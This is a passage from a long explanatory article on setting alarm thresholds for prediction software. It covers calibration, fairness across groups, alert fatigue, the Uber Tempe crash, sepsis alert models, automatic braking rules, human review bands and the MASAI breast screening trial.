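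Even when both assumptions hold, the software can meet the target on average while missing far more cases in one group of patients. *ReCIRC* (2026) describes a way to bring the miss rate for particular kinds of patient closer to the target, but it works only if the software can accurately estimate how risk varies between them. Limiting misses also leads to extra false positives, which can be reduced by training models to account for the limit. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), models trained this way produced 23% to 42% fewer false positives on tumour images.

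### Where the cost figures come from

Some cost ratios come from evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) showed doctors how to derive thresholds from data on the risks of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment. Other ratios come from asking people. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. The answers can vary a lot. For scores that predict reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates from 2.6 to more than 15, which correspond to thresholds from 28% down to about 6%.

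A common mistake is to base the threshold on the base rate without considering how much harm a false alarm or a miss would cause. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluated thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because these were above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* centred its range on the base rate of 67.5%. A threshold of 67.5% implies that a false alarm is about twice as bad as a miss, which is odd for a screening test, where a false alarm usually leads only to a further examination.

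Elkan warns against economically incoherent cost figures, which can result from measuring the two errors from different starting points. For example, a hospital might count the full price of an intensive care stay as the cost of a miss, although many of those patients would have needed intensive care even after a timely alarm. It might also count only its own expenses, which include nurses' time but leave out most of the harm from a miss, because that harm falls on the patient.

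The formula also assigns the same cost to every false alarm, but one at 3 a.m. with a single nurse on duty does more harm than one at noon, and frequent false alarms can make staff slower to respond to real ones. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the threshold can vary from case to case when the costs do.

A hospital rarely needs an exact figure. To choose between settings A and B, it only has to decide whether a miss is worse than 17 false alarms. If every plausible estimate makes a miss worse than 30 false alarms, the hospital can choose without agreeing on the precise number.

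### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, about 8% of the patients it gives an 8% risk should deteriorate. The threshold formula assumes calibration. If the software doubles every risk, a patient shown at 5% has a true risk of 2.5%. A hospital that sets its threshold at 5% because it considers a miss as bad as 19 false alarms is then acting as if a miss were as bad as 39.

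The area under the ROC curve doesn't reveal the problem, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the area unchanged. A man with a 40% risk of dangerous prostate cancer would then hear that it was 4%, and would probably decline the biopsy.

ADNEX had an excellent area under the ROC curve (0.91) in the test on 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. If a missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 6% led to the least total harm in the data. Surgeons would have had to act at a lower score because the model understated the risk.

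Engineers usually correct miscalibrated scores by comparing them with outcomes in recent local data and fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The ranking of patients stays the same. In *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, a study of brain tumours, recalibration raised the net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at the same threshold. Perfect calibration for every combination of patient characteristics cannot be achieved, as Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge, but a system with a fixed alarm threshold needs accurate probabilities mainly near that threshold. If the threshold is 5%, the alarm sounds whether the software gives a very sick patient a 40% or a 60% risk.

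Calibration can also fail when the software moves. Suppose a model is calibrated on a ward with a base rate of 2%, and the hospital installs it in a unit where the base rate is 20%. If deteriorating patients look the same in both places, and so do stable ones, the hospital can correct the odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

The correction multiplies the odds by 12.25. A patient whose risk the software estimates at 5% has a true risk of about 39%. To keep acting at a true risk of 5%, the unit would have to set the threshold for the uncorrected estimate at 0.43%.

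### Groups with different base rates

Suppose half of the 10,000 assessments concern younger patients, of whom 1% deteriorate, and half concern older patients, of whom 3% do. With the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, alarms for older patients are much more reliable:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations | 50 | 150 |
| Hits (sensitivity 80%) | 40 | 120 |
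| False alarms (specificity 90%) | 495 | 485 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 7.5% | 19.8% |

A nurse who learns that only one in 13 alarms for younger patients is correct may reasonably go to the older patient first. For 14% of alarms to be correct in each group, while the system still catches 80% of deteriorations, the hospital would have to accept 245 false alarms for younger patients and 735 for older ones. About 5% of the assessments of stable younger patients would then set off an alarm, compared with 15% for stable older patients.

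No cleverer choice of thresholds avoids this. Chouldechova showed that for any classifier

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

where p is now the group's base rate and PPV is the share of alarms that are true. If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The exceptions are a perfect classifier and one that catches nothing.

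The result explains a dispute about the COMPAS risk score. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates. Relaxing the definitions helps little, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

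A hospital therefore has to choose whether to equalise thresholds or error rates. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) favour one threshold for everyone, applied to the most accurate risk estimates available. Two patients with an 8% risk then get the same treatment whatever their age. Error rates will differ between the groups, because more of the older patients are close to the threshold or above it. Making the rates match would mean raising alarms for some lower-risk patients in one group or failing to raise them for higher-risk patients in the other.

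A system can instead use a separate threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. This equalized the rates by wrongly flagging more people in the second group, which is hard to defend when a flag means detention. The book suggests choosing the type of equality based on what the flag leads to. Equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets.

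The single threshold is the better starting point for the ward, since an alarm brings help and the aim is to reach the patients at highest risk. It is fair only if the scores are equally good for everyone, and calibration alone doesn't guarantee that. Software that ignored older patients' laboratory results and gave them all their average risk of 3% would be calibrated for that group, but at a threshold of 5% it would never raise an alarm for them.

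The records can be biased too. If doctors have tended to send patients from one group to intensive care less often than equally ill patients from other groups, software trained to predict those transfers will understate that group's risk. It will still look calibrated, because the hospital checks it against the same records. Changing the threshold won't remove this bias, so the hospital needs a better measure of who was actually ill.

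## What false alarms do to people and to designs

Frequent false alarms do more harm than the threshold formula accounts for. Nurses who keep answering alarms and finding that the patient is fine become slower to respond, and they leave some true alarms unanswered. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue when the warnings appear on a screen.

In the hypothetical hospital, setting A could help fewer patients than setting B if nurses answered a smaller share of its alarms. For every 10,000 assessments, A raises 1,140 alarms, 160 of them true, and B raises 414, 120 of them true. If nurses answered every alarm, 40 more patients would get help under A. But suppose they answer 90% of alarms under B and only 60% under A, where the phone rings almost three times as often. Then 108 patients get help under B and 96 under A, and nurses also go to 265 stable patients under B and 588 under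 A.

The hospital can count this loss as part of the harm a false alarm does. At a 90% response rate, staff using A would have reached 144 patients. Fatigue lowers that number by 48, or about one patient for every 14 of A's 686 extra false alarms. The hospital had judged a miss to be as bad as 19 false alarms, counting only the wasted trip for each false alarm. If it also counts the lost responses, a miss is as bad as about eight false alarms, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 11%.

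### How often clinicians override alerts

Measured response rates can be far below 60%. Most of the data come from warnings shown when a doctor orders a drug. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reviews older studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing alerts and so overlook the true ones too.

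Newer figures show that the override rate depends heavily on the alert and the reader. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. The rate was 57% in rheumatology and 52% in family and internal medicine, but only 4% in emergency care, which had 75 alerts. The overall rate didn't rise between 2020 and 2024, though it might have if clinicians were tiring of the alert.

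The largest difference was between patients who had taken such painkillers before and those who hadn't. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for the first group and, going by the published counts, about 4% for the second. That looks more like judgement than fatigue, although a drug a patient has tolerated can still do harm later.

An override doesn't prove that anyone was tired or careless, because the alert may have been a duplicate, badly timed or a known exception (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, 2026). *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes more direct evidence of alert fatigue from a study of British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer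 than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts, and the wards with the most alerts may also have been the busiest. Researchers still measure alert fatigue inconsistently, as *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) found, so a hospital can't look up how far its response rate will fall if it doubles the number of alarms.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

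Engineers react to false alarms too, and can build their reaction into the machine. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in automated mode hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal report on the crash, reconstructs how Uber's software classified her as the car approached at about 44 mph.

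| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
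| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified her steady path across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began.

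By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within those braking limits. Uber had designed the software to respond to that situation by sounding an alert and slowing the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because the software might detect a hazard where there was none and make the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable, because software that reclassified one woman at least seven times in under five seconds could easily have detected false emergencies too, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. In the previous 18 months, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms.

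The limit on how quickly braking force could build up also mattered. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds under the same limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Under the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Together, Uber's restrictions on braking left the car almost no means of responding to a real emergency.

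The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

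That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. They also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation, a problem closely related to automation bias. Uber's way of dealing with false alarms had depended on operators doing this well.

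Uber later removed the delay, kept the Volvo system switched on, and changed its software to retain an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. Its cars were limited to 25 mph at the time, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph, but it suggests that better tracking could prevent many of the false alarms that the delay was meant to suppress.

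### Sepsis alerts before and after the redesign

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed. A hospital therefore has good reason to accept many false alarms. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first Epic Sepsis Model after its release in 2018. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan found that the model had flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. It had also missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

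Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

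| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The redesign substantially reduced false alarms. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by version 1 had sepsis. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity varied so much between sites that a hospital copying another's threshold could get very different results. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't back yet, and some patients already have sepsis by then. When these patients (last row) are counted, the model's sensitivity drops to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

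*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, using the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests as a starting point. Sensitivity was 62%. There were six false alerts for each true one when each patient counted once, but 24 when every prediction counted, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Among patients who never developed sepsis, the score crossed the threshold in about a third of those over 69 and fewer than 1% of those under 34.

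Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it first sounds. Wong and colleagues recommend this, having found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. But Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The mute has the same weakness as Uber's one-second delay. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute then silenced the alerts that came shortly before the sepsis.

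Neither of these studies measured whether patients did better. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth (Tarabichi et al., 2022), emergency patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the sepsis warnings, compared with 3.0 hours when they didn't. An alarm with many false positives can therefore be worth having if someone is assigned to answer it. The trial took place in only one emergency department, and sepsis is easier to predict in emergency departments than on wards.

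### Limiting both errors in cars and fighter jets

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car's automatic emergency braking reacts to an obstacle that isn't there. The US safety standard FMVSS 127, which requires automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians on all new light vehicles, tries to limit both phantom braking and missed obstacles (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In the no-contact tests, a car has to avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and has to avoid pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. In the false-activation tests, it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and then between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking in either case.

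Passing these two tests shows little about how often a car will brake for nothing on the road. Suppose a car needs emergency braking once in 100,000 miles and brakes falsely once in 50,000. Two out of three emergency stops would be false, yet a typical owner would experience a false one only about every four years. To be 95% confident that the false braking rate was no higher than one in 50,000 miles, a carmaker would need about 150,000 miles of ordinary driving without a single false stop.

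The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in federal court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November the regulator, NHTSA, announced a proposal to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2026). The extension isn't final, despite the title. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models couldn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light, and the agency is asking the public for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026).

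The US Air Force dealt with the conflict by ranking the two errors. Pilots who are distracted, disoriented or unconscious sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, and such crashes account for a quarter of the fighters the Air Force lost over 40 years. Warnings hadn't solved the problem because pilots learned to ignore them, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012). A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often comes when the pilot is in no danger.

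The F-16's automatic system needs no reaction time, so it can wait longer. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path would touch the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers set three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. When the system can't meet the first two, it stays inactive, even if the aircraft will crash.

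There is a reason to rank crash prevention last among the design priorities: users may switch off a system that annoys them. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions for other aircraft, cites research that pilots switch off automation that keeps interfering. It also reports that F-16s with the system have had no ground collisions in more than eight years. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page, cites a US government estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the service life of the F-35, a newer fighter. Both sources promote the technology, but the F-16's record is hard to explain by luck because ground collisions had been the leading cause of death in Air Force fighters.

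The F-16 system and Uber's software both waited before acting. The F-16 system waits until just before recovery becomes impossible, then uses the full manoeuvre. Uber's car began its wait when it was already too late to stop within its limits. Carmakers can copy the F-16's timing only in part, because pedestrians can stop at the kerb, while mountains are fixed and mapped. A car that brakes at the last moment may also have another car close behind it.

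### Signs of a badly set alarm, and what to change

The clearest sign that false alarms are doing harm is that people don't act on true ones. A hospital can review the patients who deteriorated after an alarm and count how many a nurse saw in time. It can also track response times, the reasons for overrides, and which staff receive the most alerts. In an automated vehicle, managers should check where engineers have added delays, muted alarms or disabled safety systems to stop false alarms, and ask how many real dangers each change will hide.

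Some alerts are useless at any threshold. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment they had already completed, and another that could interrupt doctors because pharmacists hadn't yet done their part of a shared task. The remedy is to delete such alerts or send them to someone who can act on them. At one large medical centre, staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and rebuilt it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

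Tiers reserve interruptions for the most urgent cases. The hypothetical hospital could ring the nurse's phone only for the 414 alarms from setting B and put setting A's other 726 on a list for the next round. Forty of those 726 would precede a deterioration, so someone has to read the list. Grouping combines repeated warnings about one patient into a single entry. If an alert counted as true whenever sepsis developed later in the stay, staff in the four health systems would have had to evaluate only four to eight alerts for each true one, which suits a watchlist better than an emergency call. A grouped alarm should sound again if the patient's score keeps rising, or it will fail in the same way as the eight-hour mute.

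Better sensors and records can reduce false alarms without adding misses. Uber's software improved when it kept information it had been discarding, and a hospital can stop allergy warnings for a drug that the patient has since taken safely. The evidence for other remedies is weaker. Sorting alerts into tiers, requiring reasons for overriding serious alerts, and using software to suppress alerts that a prescriber usually dismisses have each shown promise, but only at single sites. Such software could also suppress alerts that the prescriber has been wrong to dismiss.

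If people still don't respond, the hospital can raise the threshold. Moving from setting A to setting B loses a quarter of the true alarms, so more patients get help only if the response rate rises by more than a third, for example from 60% to above 80%. The hospital can try B on a few wards and count how many true alarms get a response.

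## Deciding which cases go to a person

If one threshold gives a hospital too many false alarms and a higher one gives it too many misses, the hospital can use two thresholds. A person then looks more closely at the cases between them before anyone acts. Researchers call this a reject option because the software makes no decision on those cases.

### The review band

Suppose a nurse at a central desk can open a patient's chart and decide whether the ward should get an alarm. As before, a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms. Reading the chart costs 0.2, so five reviews cost as much as one false alarm. For a patient whose probability of deteriorating is p, the expected costs are:

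| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stay silent | 19p |
| Sound the alarm | 1 − p |
| Ask a nurse who is always right | 0.2 |

A review is better than silence when 0.2 < 19p, which means p > 0.2 ÷ 19, or about 1%. It is better than an alarm when 0.2 < 1 − p, which means p < 80%. The software therefore clears patients below 1% automatically, sounds the alarm automatically above 80%, and sends everyone else to the nurse. The range in between is the review band. In general, with C_R as the cost of a review:

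lower limit = C_R ÷ C_FN

upper limit = 1 − C_R ÷ C_FP

C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two outcomes and equally bad errors. In that version, if a review is counted as one-fifth as bad as an error, a person reviews the cases with a predicted probability between 20% and 80%. Counting a miss as 19 times as bad lowers only the 20% limit.

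The band exists only if a review has an expected loss below 0.95. At a risk of 5%, silence and an alarm both have an expected loss of 0.95, and at any other risk one of them has a lower expected loss.

A nurse who has time for only some of the charts in the band should first read those where a review prevents the most harm. Muric and Minton show that when all errors count equally, these are the cases closest to 50%. On the ward, they are the cases closest to the old threshold. A perfect review prevents an expected harm of 0.95 at a risk of 5%, but only 0.5 at a risk of 50%, where the alarm is more likely to be right. A review also has a greater downside when other cases are waiting, so the best threshold for escalating rises with the backlog, as Wang and Rachev (2026) found in *Operating Imperfect AI*.

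### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose the nurse misses 20% of the patients who will deteriorate but never raises a false alarm. A review now has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.2 × 19p, or 0.2 + 3.8p. It beats silence when

0.2 + 3.8p < 19p, so p > 0.2 ÷ 15.2 = 1.3%

and it beats an alarm when

0.2 + 3.8p < 1 − p, so p < 0.8 ÷ 4.8 = 17%

The upper limit falls from 80% to 17% because reviewing a high-risk patient mostly adds a chance of error. At a risk of 50%, sounding the alarm has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 2.1 for asking this nurse first. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the general case, in which a review adds a greater loss when the danger is real.

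In the earlier example of 10,000 assessments, setting A raised 1,140 alarms, of which 414 also met the stricter setting B and 726 did not.

| Plan | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A without reviews | 40 | 980 | 0 | 1,740 |
| Nurse who misses 20% reviews all 1,140 | 72 | 0 | 1,140 | 1,596 |
| Same nurse reviews 726, alarm sounds for 414 | 48 | 294 | 726 | 1,351 |
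| Nurse who is always right reviews all 1,140 | 40 | 0 | 1,140 | 988 |

Having a person review every alarm before it sounds nearly doubles the misses, unless that person is almost always right. If the nurse reviewing them is fallible, the hospital does better when the software sounds the alarm on its own for the 414 patients at highest risk and the nurse reviews the other 726.

Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). As with a single threshold, the probabilities need to be accurate mainly near the limits, but accuracy is hard to check near a lower limit of 1.3%. If a hospital finds 13 deteriorations among 1,000 patients scored near that level, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. It would therefore be sensible to set the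 lower limit somewhat below the calculated value.

### Learning to defer

The review band sends the nurse every case where the software has low confidence, including those that the nurse would find just as hard. Learning to defer instead trains the system to identify the cases that the person handles better. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule that a case should go to the person if they are at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If a model gives its reading of an X-ray a 70% chance of being right and the radiologist is right about 90% of such images, the radiologist should get the image, but the model should keep it if the radiologist is right about only 60% of them.

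Each training example consists of a case, the correct answer and the answer a person gave. The model has one output for each possible answer and one for deferring to a person. Training raises the output for the correct answer, and raises the deferral output only when the person was right. Once trained, the model defers when the deferral output is the highest. This version treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a hospital would have to give misses more weight before using it on a ward.

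The method needs a lot of data on human decisions. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) write that collecting this data is often impractical and prohibitively expensive, and that systems trained on one group of staff work poorly with newcomers. Their method needs as few as two decisions per person for each category of image, and predicts the rest. A system trained on these predictions performed nearly as well as one trained on complete data. But the people were simulated, each always right about some categories and always wrong about the others, and a nurse's mistakes are unlikely to be so regular. A hospital's existing records would be of limited help, since they mostly show what nurses decided about patients who had already set off an alarm.

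People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether a person's recent answers were right and handles more cases itself when that person tires. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, it raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.792 to 0.837, although they exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. When they replayed real answers from three people labelling everyday images, accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with standard learning to defer, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

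Mou and colleagues haven't tested the system with working clinicians, and they describe two weaknesses. It estimates how well a person is performing only from the cases it defers to them, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect when a tired person has recovered. It also leaves people with fewer cases to review, and so fewer chances to catch its errors. For the ward, a review band is better for now, because staff can see why a case reached them and the hospital can check both limits of the band.

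### Why a confident score can be wrong

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones. An ambiguous patient resembles both people who deteriorated and people who didn't, and usually gets a middling score. A patient who resembles nobody in the training data is unfamiliar and can get any score. Most classifiers learn only a boundary between the outcomes, and their confidence grows with a case's distance from it. A very unusual case can lie far from the boundary and so get a confident score.

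Suppose a simple model has learned that a patient's odds of deterioration halve with every drop of 10 beats per minute in pulse. It gives a man with a pulse of 80 a risk of 1%. If his sensor slips off and reports a pulse of zero, the model halves the odds eight times and gives him a risk of 0.004%, which is so far below the review band that nobody reviews his case.

Methods designed to measure uncertainty reduce this problem but don't remove it. In his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothes. Even with such a method, the model had very low uncertainty about some of the clothes.

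One remedy is a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before the model scores it. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a filter works with any model but usually can't detect ambiguity, so a hospital still needs the review band as well. Developers can also train a model to be less confident on deliberately unfamiliar examples. According to *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026), developers usually choose these examples by rules of thumb, which don't specifically target the inputs where overconfidence is most likely.

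### Other reasons to escalate

Some triggers don't depend on the model's confidence. The simplest sends a case to a person when it falls outside the conditions the system was designed for. If the developer trained the ward software on adults, a 15-year-old's case should go to a doctor whatever the score, and the software can check the patient's age without any statistics. A driverless taxi can have a similar limit for snow or flooded roads.

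A system can also send a case to a person when its sensors disagree. If the heart monitor shows a pulse of 140 and the finger clip shows 70, at least one is wrong, and a nurse can check by taking the pulse at the patient's wrist. Developers can compare the outputs of several models in the same way, and Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems that decline to make a prediction when their models strongly disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that a result is right than disagreement is that something is wrong, because sensors or models can fail together.

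Irreversible actions need a much higher limit for acting automatically. Suppose the software could start a drug that sometimes causes severe bleeding, and that giving it wrongly is as bad as 20 false alarms, while a review is as bad as 0.2 false alarms. If the reviewer is always right, the upper limit is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 20, or 99%. A hospital will seldom have enough data to trust a score at that level, so it is simpler to send every such case to a doctor. This works only if there is time to ask, whereas a car about to hit someone has to brake before consulting a person.

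Finally, a request for help from a patient, relative or nurse should reach a clinician even if the software rates the patient as safe, because these people notice things that no sensor records.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a rule of this kind. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a system that used an AI score to assign each mammogram to one reader or two.

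In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe using software called Transpara to decide whether one or two radiologists read each screening examination. Transpara scored examinations from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth expected at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them. They were told to call back every woman whose examination scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

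The score was one of several triggers. Radiologists could also send a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, ask for new images if the quality was poor, or call a woman back because she had reported a lump. Examinations that the software failed to process got the standard reading.

Lång and colleagues checked safety after about 80,000 women had enrolled. The trial could have stopped if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1. The results by score show why the rule saved so much work:

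| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of examinations that went to two readers contained 85% of the cancers found. Reported symptoms accounted for 26% of the women called back with low software risk scores (1 to 9), compared with under 3% of those with a score of 10.

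Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the results for all the women:

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers per woman screened in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. They called back only 39% of the women in the top 1%, so they weren't simply following the software.

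These figures leave out the cancers that nobody found, some of which appear before the next screening and are called interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI support leads to at most 20% more interval cancers, but it did not show that AI support leads to fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers based on 82 cases with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

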